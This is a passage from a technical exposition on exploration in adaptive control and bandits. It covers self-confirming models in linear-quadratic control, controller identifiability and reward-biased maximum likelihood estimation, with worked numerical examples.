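Slivkins and colleagues describe the evidence from large experiments on greedy learning as mixed. Exploration proved necessary in some settings, but greedy learning performed well in others, including some tested by Bietti and colleagues in 2021.

The theory is compatible with this, partly because its lower bound on the probability of getting stuck can be extremely small. With ten arms and a Γ of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be e^(−1000). Even if the probability were one in a million and the gap in reward were 0.2, the expected loss over a million rounds would be only 0.2, the same as from one deliberate pull of the inferior arm. Regret that grows in proportion to time can therefore be negligible over any realistic period, and an algorithm that explores may lose more.

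But the true probability can be far higher than the lower bound of e^(−1000). It is at least 15% in the two-armed bandit with payment probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and about 20% in Keskin and Zeevi's first example. The losses are also more uneven than an average suggests. A seller in the pricing example loses nothing after learning the true curve, but loses 11% of the best possible revenue in every period after settling on the false one.

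In some other cases, greedy learning succeeds because users vary. Slivkins and colleagues cite results showing that it can also do well when many arms are nearly optimal, because a learner that abandons the best arm can still find another almost as good. Neither explanation applies to a seller with one product, similar customers and an unknown demand curve.

Exploration also has drawbacks that regret does not measure. It gives some users a worse choice to benefit later ones, and it makes software harder to build and maintain. On a review site, there may be no way to make customers explore. Each customer reads the reviews and buys the product that looks best, so the customers together behave like a greedy learner, and a good product with a few unlucky early reviews may never get another buyer.

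## When can a linear system be controlled well without exploring?

When the inputs to a linear system follow a fixed rule, as in the heated room, the effects of state and input can be impossible to tell apart in the data. This can happen even though random disturbances keep changing the state, and the controller responds with different inputs. That variation makes linear control look safer than a bandit or a pricing problem.

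In *linear-quadratic control*, the state x is a list of n numbers, the input u is a list of m numbers, and

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise.

The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes the effect of the input u. At each step, the controller observes the state x and receives a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q penalizes large states and R penalizes large inputs. If A and B are known, the best policy is linear feedback, u = Kx, where the *gain* K follows from A, B, Q and R by a standard formula.

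Substituting u = Kx into the first equation gives

x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t) + noise.

Data collected with this gain can determine only the *closed-loop matrix* A + BK, however long the controller runs. That matrix has n² entries, while A and B together have n² + nm. Noise doesn't help distinguish A from B, because any disturbance to x changes u by exactly K times that disturbance.

### A wrong model that predicts everything

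Take one state and one input, with Q, R and the noise variance all equal to 1. The lowest possible average cost is then the positive number P that solves

P = 1 + a²P/(1 + b²P),

and the best gain is K = −abP/(1 + b²P). A learner that believes a = 1 and b = 1 gets P = 1.618 and K = −0.618. It expects a closed-loop coefficient of 1 − 0.618 = 0.382.

Suppose the true values are a = 1.618 and b = 2. The real closed-loop coefficient is then 1.618 − 2 × 0.618, which is also 0.382. The learner sees the behavior and cost it predicted, but a gain of −0.698 would have reduced the cost to 1.564.

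| Model (a, b) | Best gain under the model | True closed-loop coefficient with that gain | Lowest cost under the model | True cost with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.618, 2), the truth | −0.698 | 0.223 | 1.564 | 1.564 |
| (1, 1) | −0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 | 1.618 |
| (0.818, 0.4) | −0.5 | 0.618 | 2.023 | 2.023 |

This is the one-sided bias in terms of cost. Both false models overstate the lowest possible cost, by 3% and 29%, and the learner incurs the difference at every step.

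The mistake can be very likely. Suppose the learner considers only the first two models, starts with them tied and breaks ties in favor of the true one. As in the machine-repair example, the chance of abandoning the true model depends on how far ahead the false model is when it first takes the lead. Under the optimal gain, the two models predict closed-loop coefficients of 0.223 and 0.302, so a typical observation changes their likelihood ratio by less than 10%, and the ratio is barely above 1 when the false model first takes the lead. By the same martingale argument, the learner abandons the true model in more than nine runs out of ten. It then applies the gain of −0.618, under which both models make the same predictions, so it never switches back.

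Knowing either a or b in advance would prevent this. If b = 2 were known, a learner that observed a closed-loop coefficient of 0.382 under a gain of −0.618 could solve for a = 1.618.

### Why the true parameters usually have to be identified

A learner needs only the right gain, and many false models have the same optimal gain as the true system. But Polderman (1986), in *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control*, proved that finding such a model is in general no easier than finding the true system.

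The scalar case needs only a little algebra. Let r be the input cost, 1 in the example. A model's optimal gain must satisfy

rK + bP(a + bK) = 0,

which says that a small change in the input would no longer lower the cost. Now suppose the learner has settled on some nonzero gain K. The data give it the closed-loop coefficient a + bK, and this coefficient and K determine P. If the coefficient isn't zero, the equation then has exactly one solution for b, and a follows. So each such gain has one model that would keep the learner there, just as each price had one straight-line demand curve that would keep the seller there. For the optimal gain, that one model is the truth.

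Polderman credited the one-dimensional case to Lin, Kumar and Seidman in 1985 and extended it to systems with many states and inputs, without assuming any particular estimation method. When A is invertible, the true model is the only one that both has the correct optimal gain and predicts the data seen under that gain. In continuous time, this holds for every A. The proof uses a stronger form of the one-sided bias, in which a self-confirming model's lowest cost is at least the true lowest cost from every starting state, not only on average.

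The theorem identifies where a learner could stop, but not how often it does. Polderman worked with a system without noise and did not claim that any estimation method converges to a self-confirming model when there are several states. Campi and Kumar cite a proof that least squares can settle on a false linear model with positive probability when there are finitely many candidates. They also report that, for almost all systems with noise, the least-squares estimate converges, and its remaining error is confined to combinations of state and input on which the learner gathers only finite information.

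### The exception for minimum-variance control

If inputs carry no penalty (r = 0), the optimality condition reduces to a + bK = 0. The controller cancels all predictable movement, leaving only noise. Once a learner has settled on such a model, the real system's closed-loop coefficient is also zero, so the learner's gain must equal −a/b for the true a and b, which is optimal.

This is *minimum-variance control*, which aims only to keep the output steady. It explains why the false model in Campi and Kumar's example did no harm. In *Adaptive control & identification*, Polderman (1989) calls such a case a "conflux" of identification and control, rather than a conflict.

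Kumar (1984) argued in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?* that the good results then being proved for certainty-equivalent control depended on the minimum-variance objective. If the cost also penalizes the variance of the input, the learner generally will not reach the optimal control law, although it can if the input takes effect only after a long enough delay. Lin, Kumar and Seidman developed the argument in a 1985 paper with nearly the same title.

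*Pole placement* is another objective that causes no conflict. Its goal is a closed loop with prescribed dynamics, such as a given speed of return to zero. If the learner's model has those dynamics under the chosen feedback, and the data match the model, then the real system has them too. In *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems* (1994), van Schuppen proved that certainty equivalence is safe in this sense for both objectives, but not for linear-quadratic control. He conjectured that it is safe exactly when the value of the objective can be determined from the closed loop's output.

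Although the boundary is exactly r = 0 in theory, a small positive r causes little trouble in practice. With r = 0.01 and the true coefficients from the table, a false model can still make a gain of −0.618 look optimal, but only with b = 0.014, when the true value is 2. A rough estimate of the actuator's strength would rule that model out. Smaller errors do little harm. If a learner estimated b at half its true value, and adjusted a so that the optimal closed loop looked unchanged, it would choose a gain of −0.803 instead of −0.807 and raise its cost by less than 0.01%.

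### What adding noise to the input costs

The general remedy is to add a little random noise to the input, so that u is no longer an exact multiple of x. The noise raises the cost, so the controller has to add less of it over time.

The best rate of reduction depends on how much a wrong gain increases regret. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, proved that for any linear policy, regret is of the same order as the total squared difference between the policy's inputs and those the optimal gain would have given, apart from a term for the final state. An early mistake therefore has no lasting effect on the order of the regret once the controller switches to the right gain.

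If the variance of the added noise shrinks like t^(−1/2), the noise causes a total loss of about √T over T steps, as the squared deviations do in controlled variance pricing. The information the noise provides about the hidden combination of A and B then grows like √t, so the squared error in the gain shrinks like 1/√t. The total loss from this error is also proportional to √T. Less noise would reduce the first loss and increase the second.

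Mania and colleagues proved in 2019 that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. This is possible because the loss is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error, as described at the start. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, the best schedule would give regret of order T^(2/3), the rate obtained in a 2018 analysis. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) credits this line of work, including a 2020 paper by Simchowitz and Foster, with showing that certainty equivalence has the best possible dependence on T when A and B are both unknown.

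That lower bound applies to the worst case. Campi and Kumar's alternative of biasing the estimate toward low-cost models faces the same limit, since it also has to handle unknown A and B. A learner that knows some of the system's structure may do much better.

### Controller identifiability

Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, worked out which kinds of structure help. The learner knows that A and B depend linearly on some unknown parameters, apart from a known constant part. A change in the parameters alters A by ΔA and B by ΔB. It is *invisible* under the optimal gain K if

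ΔA + ΔB K = 0,

because the closed loop then stays the same. *Controller identifiability* holds if no invisible change alters the optimal gain, to a first approximation. The learner may then remain ignorant of part of the system, provided that part doesn't affect what it should do.

One of Liu's examples has two states and one input. The first state follows x₁(t+1) = 0.6x₁(t) + u(t) + noise, and the second is pure noise. The cost is 0.82x₁² + x₂² + u², and the best input is −0.3x₁. Two changes to this system would not show up in data collected under that input.

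- The term s(0.3x₁ + u) enters the second state. It is zero whenever u = −0.3x₁, and any other input would only add to the variance of x₂. The best input is therefore still −0.3x₁ for every s, and the change is harmless.
- The same term enters the first state, which now follows x₁(t+1) = (0.6 + 0.3s)x₁(t) + (1 + s)u(t) + noise. The closed-loop coefficient is still 0.3. But the input has become more powerful, and for s = 0.2 the best input is about −0.324x₁. The learner needs to know about this change and cannot see it.

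Liu uses the condition to classify *local minimax regret*, the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee over a small neighborhood of systems. The neighborhood is centered on a nominal model, which the learner knows, and its radius is proportional to T^(−1/4). The classification assumes that inputs have a positive cost and that the noise meets some regularity conditions. There are three cases.

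1. If the optimal gain does not change to first order in any direction, regret stays bounded.
2. If the gain changes in some direction but never in an invisible one, regret grows like log T.
3. If the gain changes in an invisible direction, regret grows like √T.

The √T comes from the size of the neighborhood. A controller that never learns and keeps the nominal gain has a gain error of at most order T^(−1/4). Its loss per step is therefore at most of order T^(−1/2), which adds up to at most order √T over T steps. In the third case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

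Suppose a policy has regret R. Its inputs differ from the optimal ones by a total squared amount of order R, and these differences are nearly the only evidence about an invisible change. Variation in the optimal gain across the neighborhood adds at most about √T to this total. The squared error in the gain is therefore at least of order 1/(R + √T), so the regret over the run is at least of order T/(R + √T). Since R must be at least this large, it must grow at least like √T.

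In the second case, ordinary operation provides the data needed to improve the gain. The squared error in the gain after t steps is of order 1/t, which sums to about log T over T steps. Liu's algorithm adds no noise. It holds each gain fixed for a period twice as long as the last, estimates the closed-loop matrix by least squares, and updates only the visible part of the model. In simulations of up to 16,384 steps, its loss grew roughly like log T. The error in the full set of parameters leveled off at the size of the invisible part, while the error in the gain kept falling.

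When A is nonsingular and the objective penalizes inputs, the condition requires every unknown parameter to be visible under the optimal gain. This agrees with Polderman's result. The harmless invisible change above exists only because A is singular in that example, where the second state has no influence on the future.

### Learning without a nominal model

Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, allow some or all inputs to go unpenalized and don't assume that the learner starts near the true parameters. Their learner works in two phases and must be given a gain that stabilizes the system, rough bounds on the system's parameters, and the length of the run.

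1. For a number of steps proportional to log T, it applies the stabilizing gain plus random noise. This warm-up needs to reach only a fixed accuracy, but the chance of failure must be as small as 1/T², because one bad start could cost an amount proportional to T.
2. It then applies the certainty-equivalent gain without added noise and updates the estimate at regular intervals. If the state or the gain becomes too large, it returns to the stabilizing gain for good.

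If controller identifiability holds at the true system, expected regret is at most of order log² T. Consider a scalar system where a and b are both unknown and the input is not penalized. The optimal gain is −a/b. The changes to a and b that closed-loop data cannot reveal multiply both by the same factor, so they don't change the optimal gain. The learner can therefore do well without finding a or b. If the input is penalized at all, the condition fails for the same system.

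When a system has more states than inputs, the learner needs both free inputs and knowledge of the *range* of B, which is the set of directions in which the inputs can push the state. Under an optimal gain with free inputs, no further push in those directions would increase the reward. This remains true if an invisible change only alters the strength of the inputs or mixes them, so the same gain stays optimal. If the change let the inputs push in a new direction, a different gain could be better.

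Vignola and colleagues illustrate this with a pole balanced on a moving cart. The pole's length fixes the ratio between the effects of a force on the cart and on the pole, so measuring the pole is enough to determine the range of B, even if the motor's strength and the cart's mass are unknown. They simulated the linearized system for 700,000 steps with 100 random seeds. Regret was consistent with the logarithmic bound when they gave the learner the range, and grew visibly faster when they did not.

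One proven lower bound covers a family of two-state systems in which an unknown θ between −0.05 and 0.05 measures the effect of the input on the first state. At θ = 0 the best input is zero, which reveals nothing about θ, and the condition fails. The condition holds at every other θ, but near zero the best inputs are so small that learning is very slow. No method can keep worst-case regret over the whole family below order √T, even with free inputs.

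The constant in that bound is tiny. With free inputs, regret after T steps is at least 0.00036√T − 2.4, which is positive only after about 44 million steps. The theorem establishes how fast regret grows, but it doesn't show that the loss would be large enough for an engineer to notice.

The same family suggests that van Schuppen's conjecture needs a restriction. A learner whose estimate is θ = 0 applies no input, so its observations match its predictions exactly and it never finds the better policy. This happens even though the objective depends only on the state it observes. If θ is actually 0.05, the learner loses about 0.00015 per step out of a total cost of 2.06.

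Of the two 2026 guarantees, Liu's holds uniformly over a neighborhood but requires the learner to start with a model close to the truth. The guarantee from Vignola and colleagues requires no such model, but its constant grows without limit as the true system approaches one where the condition fails.

| What the learner starts with | Method | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown A and B, no helpful structure | Certainty equivalence with decaying input noise | √T, up to logarithmic factors |
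| Controller identifiability at the true system, and a stabilizing gain | Certainty equivalence after a short warm-up | At most log² T |
| A nominal model within order T^(−1/4), and controller identifiability there | Certainty equivalence on the visible part | log T, or bounded if the gain barely changes |
| The same nominal model, without controller identifiability | Keeping the nominal gain | √T |

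### What to check before leaving out the noise

An engineer can test the condition at the current estimate. The first step is to list the changes to A and B that prior knowledge still allows, and keep those with ΔA + ΔB K = 0. By a formula of Liu's, an invisible change alters the optimal gain by approximately

−(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ ΔBᵀP(A + BK),

where P is now the matrix that gives the optimal future cost. If this is zero for every change on the list, ordinary operation provides all the information the controller needs. Knowing B exactly is enough, because ΔB is then zero.

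The size of the change in gain matters, as well as whether it is zero. In the scalar system with a = 1.618 and b = 2, an invisible error of 1 in b changes the gain by about 0.048 when the input cost is 1, but by only 0.001 when the input cost is 0.01. The estimate may also be wrong, and a system that passes at one estimate may be close to one that fails, so the engineer should repeat the calculation across the plausible range of models.

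When the condition fails, a single separate measurement, such as calibrating the actuator, can supply the missing part of B and may add less cost than permanent noise. Without such a measurement, the value of probing depends on how long the controller will run. In the scalar example with an input cost of 1, a learner stuck at a gain of −0.618 could add noise to its input until the data favored the true model over the model (1, 1) by 100 to 1. This would add about 69 to the total cost on average, whatever the variance of the noise, because weaker noise adds less cost per step but takes proportionally longer. The better gain lowers the cost by 0.054 per step, so the savings would offset the added cost after about 1,300 steps.

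## How does favoring high-reward models correct the bias?

A certainty-equivalent learner can get stuck on a false model because that model's lead over the true one stops changing. In the earlier examples, L's lead over H stayed at 3.5 to 1 and D's lead over T at 4 to 1, and both false models predicted less reward than the true one. Kumar and Becker therefore added a bonus for models with a high best reward and made it grow until it exceeds any fixed lead.

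### The definition

At time t, the learner chooses the model θ that maximizes

f(J\*(θ))^α(t) × (likelihood of the data under θ).

Here f is any positive, strictly increasing function, and α(t) is the *bias weight*. The weight must grow without limit, but α(t)/t must go to zero. This method is *reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation*, or RBMLE. Taking logarithms gives an equivalent rule, which is to maximize

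α(t) × log f(J\*(θ)) + log-likelihood of θ.

If a model keeps mispredicting what the learner sees, its log-likelihood falls behind the true model's roughly in proportion to time t, and a bonus that grows more slowly than t can't offset this gap for long. But if a wrong model's log-likelihood lead over the true model has stopped changing, even a very slowly growing bonus will eventually exceed that lead.

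The learner then follows the optimal policy for its chosen model, so it is still certainty-equivalent, and only its estimate has changed. It never takes random or scheduled actions to gather data. According to Mete and colleagues, RBMLE was the first method outside Bayesian statistics to achieve the best long-run average reward without forced exploration.

Some papers divide the log-likelihood by t. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete et al.), for example, maximizes the average log-likelihood per step plus a weight times J\*(θ). The weight must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that t times the weight grows without limit. Multiplying this expression by t gives the rule above, with f(J) = e^J and α(t) equal to t times the weight. A weight of ln t in Kumar and Becker's form is therefore (ln t)/t in the averaged form.

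### Why it works for a finite set of models

Suppose the set of models is finite and includes the true model p, and that every policy keeps visiting every state. To shorten the proof, suppose also that the learner keeps each estimate for a block of steps, with a fixed length that gives it some chance of reaching every state.

1. Models that promise too little drop out. Take a model θ with J\*(θ) < J\*(p). By the martingale argument, its likelihood divided by p's converges to a finite limit, so its lead is bounded. Its bonus falls behind p's by α(t) × log[f(J\*(p))/f(J\*(θ))], which grows without limit. From some time on, p therefore scores higher than θ. Because the set is finite, there is also a time after which the learner uses only models with J\*(θ) ≥ J\*(p).
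2. Models that mispredict their own results become rare. Suppose θ is wrong about some transition under its own policy. Each block in which the learner uses θ lowers θ's log-likelihood relative to p's by at least some fixed amount on average, and the other blocks don't raise it on average. The learner can choose θ at time t only if its bonus makes up the total loss, and θ's advantage in bonus is proportional to α(t). The number of blocks spent on θ is therefore at most of order α(t). Since α(t)/t goes to zero, so does the share of time spent on θ.
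3. The remaining models have optimal policies. Except for a vanishing share of the time, the model in use passes both tests. If π is its policy, then

J\*(p) ≤ J\*(θ) = J(θ, π) = J(p, π) ≤ J\*(p).

The first and last terms are equal, so all the terms are equal and π is optimal in the real system. The learner's average reward converges to J\*(p).

The steps after the first inequality also hold for an ordinary certainty-equivalent learner, and they produce the one-sided bias. The bonus adds the first inequality. The middle equality depends on closed-loop identification, and it still holds with the bonus because α grows slowly.

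The result holds in the *Cesàro* sense, meaning for averages over time. A sequence of zeros with ones at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has no ordinary limit, but its average goes to zero. The learner's estimate can behave the same way. If a false model has a higher optimal reward than the true one, its bonus keeps growing while the learner isn't testing it, so the learner returns to it forever, at longer and longer intervals. Hung and Hsieh summarize the proof as if the estimate and the policy had ordinary limits, but in such cases neither has one.

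The argument also doesn't guarantee that the estimate is true, although *Optimistic World Models* says that it converges to the true model. Suppose the machine's owner considers T and a model in which overhauls work 80% of the time and patches only 10%. The best running time is 80% under both models, so they get the same bonus, and overhauls are the best choice under both. If the false model scores higher, the owner may believe it forever, though without losing any reward.

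### The two-model bandit with a bonus

Let f(J) = J and α(t) = ln t. The best average reward is 0.8 under H and 0.5 under L, so H's bonus exceeds L's by ln t × ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 ln t.

Suppose H is true and the first pull of arm B pays nothing, which puts L ahead by ln 3.5, or 1.25. The RBMLE learner switches to A, as an ordinary certainty-equivalent learner would, but it returns to B once 0.47 α exceeds 1.25, or α exceeds 2.67. Since α = ln t, this happens at t = 15. If B fails again, L's lead doubles to 2.5 and the learner waits until about round 207. The learner returns to B however many times it fails at the start, and since B pays 80% of the time, H eventually gains a lead that it never loses.

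Now suppose L is true. Each pull of B lowers H's log-likelihood relative to L's by 0.58 on average. The learner keeps pulling B only while the bonus outweighs the accumulated drop, so after t rounds it has pulled B about 0.47 ln t / 0.58 times, or 0.8 ln t. That is 7 to 8 pulls in 10,000 rounds. The exact average is about one pull higher, because the evidence usually overshoots the threshold on the last failure. Each pull of B reduces expected reward by 0.2, so the total loss after 10,000 rounds is less than 2. Another 90,000 rounds would add about two pulls.

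The bonus thus makes the learner test its pessimistic errors as well as its optimistic ones.

### A weight that is too small or too large

Both conditions on α are necessary, as other weights in the same bandit show.

| Bias weight α(t) | If H is true | If L is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary certainty equivalence) | Abandons B forever with probability 41% | Soon drops B |
| 5, constant | Abandons B forever with probability 7% | Pulls B about 5 times, then never again |
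| ln t | Always returns to B | Pulls B about 0.8 ln t times |
| 0.1t | Always returns to B | Pulls B in about 8% of rounds forever |

With a constant weight of 5, the bonus favors H by at most 2.35. That is enough to outweigh a likelihood ratio of up to 10.5 to 1 in favor of L, but two failures at the start produce a ratio of 12.25 to 1. A larger constant makes permanent failure rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

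A constant weight, which keeps the bonus bounded, still suits a learner that values the near future more. A weight of about 4 makes the learner abandon B when the evidence favors L over H by about 6.7 to 1. If the two models started with even odds, H's probability is then 13%. Feldbaum's ideal learner abandons B at the same point when its discount factor is 0.9. The two rules are identical for this bandit. A learner that weighs all rounds equally must never stop testing permanently, so its bonus must keep growing.

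A weight proportional to t causes the opposite failure. With α = 0.1t, H's advantage in bonus grows by 0.047 per round. Pulling B in 8% of rounds lowers H's relative log-likelihood at the same average rate, so when L is true, the learner keeps returning to H and loses 0.016 per round indefinitely. With α = 1.3t, H's advantage in bonus grows faster than its relative log-likelihood can fall, even if the learner pulls B in every round. The learner therefore pulls B in nearly every round, expecting an average of 0.8 and receiving 0.3. Closed-loop identification then fails, so the middle step in the proof's chain no longer holds.

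### From bandits to unknown Markov chains

In a bandit with many unlinked arms, the learner can score each arm separately instead of searching through combinations of arm values. Becker and Kumar showed in 1981 that when arms pay 0 or 1, RBMLE reduces to an *index policy*, in which each arm gets a number that depends only on its own record and the current α, and the learner pulls the arm with the highest number. Liu, Hsieh and colleagues extended this to a broad family of reward distributions in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019).

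The derivation is simplest when every arm has Gaussian rewards with the same known variance. Liu and colleagues choose f so that the bonus is α(t) times the best arm's mean, divided by the variance.

1. Suppose that a particular arm is the best one. The bonus then depends only on that arm's mean, so the other arms keep their ordinary estimates.
2. If this arm has paid an average of m over n pulls, raising its assumed mean by d lowers the log-likelihood by nd²/2 and raises the bonus by αd, both divided by the variance. The best choice is d = α/n.
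3. Substituting this value gives a total score that, apart from factors shared by all arms, is

m + α(t)/(2n).

The learner pulls the arm with the highest score. Suppose α is 10, one arm has averaged 0.5 over 1,000 pulls, and another has averaged 0.3 over 10 pulls. The scores are 0.505 and 0.8, so the learner tries the second arm. If that arm's average stays at 0.3, the learner stops pulling it after about 25 pulls, including the first 10. When α has grown to 20, the learner pulls it about 25 more times.

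The original theorem for Markov chains requires a finite list of candidate models, which an engineer rarely has. Kumar and Lin (1982), in *Optimal adaptive controllers for unknown Markov chains*, assumed no prior information about the transition probabilities except a list of impossible transitions. An engineer usually gets this list as a by-product of modeling the system. The list matters because the learner can use it to distinguish impossible transitions from rare ones it hasn't seen yet, and the best reward under a model can depend on that difference.

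Borkar's 1990 version covers chains with countably many states, a continuous range of actions, and unknown parameters that can take any values in a closed and bounded region. Borkar proved that a variant of the scheme reaches the optimal average cost with probability one.

### Cost-biased linear control

Linear control has costs instead of rewards, so the bonus must favor models with low costs. Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, write the rule as choosing the matrices A and B that minimize

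α(t) × J\*(A, B) + Σ‖x(s+1) − Ax(s) − Bu(s)‖²,

where J\* is now the lowest possible average cost. The sum is the squared prediction error over all steps so far. Control theorists often call this version *cost-biased* estimation.

Kumar proved in 1983 that favoring high-reward models achieves the optimal cost for linear-quadratic-Gaussian systems when the set of candidate models is finite. A second paper that year covered nonlinear systems and general state spaces, again for finite sets. The extension to a continuous set of linear models took until 1998, because the first step of the proof fails there. Each false model's lead over the true model is still finite, but with infinitely many models these leads may have no common upper limit, so a slowly growing bonus may never exceed them all.

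Campi and Kumar solved this by comparing the false models with a substitute for the true model. The substitute uses the least-squares estimate for the combinations of parameters that the data keep revealing, such as a + bK in a scalar system whose gain settles at K, and the true values for the rest. The learner can't compute this substitute, which is used only in the proof, but it has two useful properties.

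- It converges to the true model.
- Its squared error exceeds the smallest possible squared error by only a bounded amount.

Every model's lead over the substitute is therefore bounded, and the bonus eventually excludes every model whose cost is too high by a fixed amount, however small. To prove the two properties, Campi and Kumar treat the true parameters as a random draw from a continuous distribution, so the theorem holds for all true systems except possibly a set with zero volume.

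An optimistic estimate may lead to a gain that makes the real system unstable, and the state can then grow quickly. Campi and Kumar proved that the number of steps with a gain far from the optimal one is at most of order α(t). They require α to grow more slowly than log t, which makes such steps rare enough that the average squared state stays bounded.

They suspect that this limit is stricter than necessary, and it can make the correction slow. In the earlier scalar example, the lowest possible cost is 1.564 under the true model and 1.618 under the false model (1, 1). If the false model's likelihood is 1.1 times the true model's, the bonus outweighs that advantage once its weight α reaches about 3.5. A weight of ln t reaches that value at about step 35, but √(ln t), which satisfies the theorem, takes around 300,000 steps.

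Campi and Kumar assumed that the controller observes the whole state. Prandini and Campi (2000), in *A Self-Optimizing Adaptive LQG Control Scheme for Input-Output Systems*, studied systems described only by their inputs and outputs. They added a second term to the estimation rule to keep the estimate from changing too quickly.

### Betting on the best

Campi (1997), in *Achieving Optimality in Adaptive Control*, then separated the idea from likelihoods altogether with the "bet on the best" principle, which has three steps.

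1. Find all the models that the data have not yet refuted.
2. Select the one with the lowest optimal cost.
3. Apply the control that is optimal for that model.

If the controller's cost is higher than the selected model predicted, the data will eventually rule out that model. If the cost matches the prediction, no remaining model predicts a lower cost. The true model is among those remaining, so the controller is already achieving the lowest possible cost.

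Campi gives an example in which ordinary certainty equivalence fails. The system is x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise, and the controller is given that a is between 0 and 1 and that b = 1.6a − 0.6. If it estimates that a = 1 and b = 1, its best input is −0.625x. With that input, every possible model has the same closed-loop coefficient, 0.375, so the estimate never changes again. Suppose a is really 0 and b is −0.6. The best input is then zero, which gives a cost of 1.04, but the controller's input gives a cost of 1.67. If the state starts at 1 and the first input is zero, there is about a 16% chance that the controller gets stuck this way after a single noisy observation.

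Under the new principle, the controller begins with a = 0, the model with the lowest cost, and applies no input. In this case the model is correct. If a were really 1, the state would drift away with no input to correct it, and the data would soon contradict the model.

Campi proves that the principle reaches the optimal average cost under two conditions. The test must eventually reject any sequence of models whose predicted costs are lower than the costs incurred, and it may reject the true model only finitely often. For a scalar linear system, Campi keeps all models within a set distance of the least-squares estimate. The squared distance, scaled by the amount of data, grows faster than the logarithm of the sum of squared states but slower than the square of that logarithm. A narrower region might exclude the true model, and a wider one might keep models inconsistent with the data. These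 limits serve the same purpose as the two conditions on α.

The main difference is that RBMLE lets a high predicted reward make up for a poor fit, whereas the new rule rejects any model whose fit falls below a cutoff and chooses among the rest by predicted reward alone. In *Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems*, Bittanti and Campi (2006) developed the new rule into a general version of cost biasing, which they say may achieve optimality where more standard versions fail.

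### What the bonus costs to compute

RBMLE uses J\*(θ) to choose a model, so it must solve a planning problem for every candidate, not just the best-fitting one. If there are few candidates, the learner can solve these problems once, before it starts, and store the answers.

When the set of models is continuous, the learner has to plan as part of its search for an estimate. Mete and colleagues show that for a finite Markov decision process, the learner can instead score each policy by the highest value, over all models, of α(t)J(θ, π) plus the log-likelihood. But even a system with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies, and each score requires its own optimization. Their algorithm limits how often it does this calculation by keeping each policy for an episode twice as long as the last, so a million steps need only about 20 updates.

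Computation is also a difficulty in linear control. An engineer can update an ordinary least-squares estimate with little computation after each observation, but Campi and Kumar's rule requires a new minimization over the whole set of candidate models. They left a recursive version as an open problem.

### How to choose the weight

Kumar and Becker's conditions concern only the limit. Any finite number of values of α can change without affecting the theorem, so an engineer can't use it to choose the weight for the first million steps. The theorem doesn't help with choosing f either, though that choice can matter a great deal. Suppose every reward in the two-model bandit were higher by 10. The problem would be the same, but the best rewards would be 10.8 and 10.5. With f(J) = J and α(t) = ln t, the learner would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds to return to B after one failure, instead of 15. Choosing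 f(J) = e^J would avoid this increase, because the bonus would then depend only on the difference between the two rewards.

Even without the added 10, ln t is a poor choice of weight for this bandit. When H is true, each further failure at the start has a probability of only 0.2 but makes the learner wait 14 times as long. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.8% and keep the learner away from B until about round 3,000. Four have a probability of 0.16% and keep it away until about round 43,000. These rare long waits dominate the average, and expected regret grows slightly faster than √T. The average loss per round still goes to zero, as the theorem guarantees.

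Increasing C in the weight C ln t shortens the waits. The chance that L ever leads by a factor of x is at most 1/x, and the learner then waits until about round x^(2.13/C), so the expected total wait is finite if C exceeds 2.13. A larger C also means more tests when L is true. With C = 2.5, the learner would then pull B about 2 ln t times, or around 18 times in 10,000 rounds.

The right constant thus depends on the possible rewards, which a learner usually doesn't know in advance. Liu and colleagues guarantee logarithmic regret for Gaussian arms if C is at least 256 times the variance divided by the gap between the two best arms. When the gap is unknown, they estimate it during the run.

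For Markov decision processes, the formula from Mete and colleagues also requires the gap between the best and second-best policies and the smallest nonzero transition probability. For the machine with two kinds of repair, the formula gives a weight of more than 4,700 by step 1,000. With the same form of bonus, a weight of 10.4 would be enough to make the owner try another overhaul.

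## How does reward biasing compare with other ways of exploring?

Kumar and Becker proved that a learner with a reward bonus eventually earns the best possible average reward. Hung and Hsieh point out that this result implies regret grows more slowly than T, but doesn't establish how much more slowly or how to choose α(t).

Even a very weak method can bring the average loss to zero. In the two-armed bandit that pays with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, suppose a greedy learner also pulls the arm that looks worse in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its average loss goes to zero because it never abandons an arm for good. But by round T it has made only about 1.44 ln T of these tests, and the chance that the better arm still looks worse shrinks only like T^(−0.13). Expected regret therefore grows roughly like T^0.87, so a run ten times as long cuts the average loss per round by only about a quarter.

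### What Lai and Robbins asked for

In 1985 Lai and Robbins studied learners whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every bandit of a given type. They showed that the lowest possible regret for such a learner is about c log T, where c depends on the bandit.

The logarithm arises because the learner must rule out models in which the worse arm is actually the better one. In the example, the worse arm gives a reward half the time, but in one such model its probability of reward is slightly above 0.7. Each pull of the arm gives an average of 0.087 nats of evidence against this model. Suppose the learner stopped pulling the arm after collecting ½ ln T nats. If the alternative model were true, equally misleading results would occur with probability about 1/√T. The learner would then neglect the best arm for most of the T rounds, which would add expected regret of order √T.

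To keep regret below every power of T, the learner needs about ln T nats of evidence, or 11.5 ln T pulls of the worse arm. Each pull loses 0.2, so regret is about 2.3 ln T. After a million rounds that is about 32, compared with at least 30,000 for a greedy learner with no scheduled tests. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) gives the formula for unlinked arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1. The learner must pull an arm whose mean is Δ below the best 2 ln T/Δ² times, which adds 2 ln T/Δ to regret.

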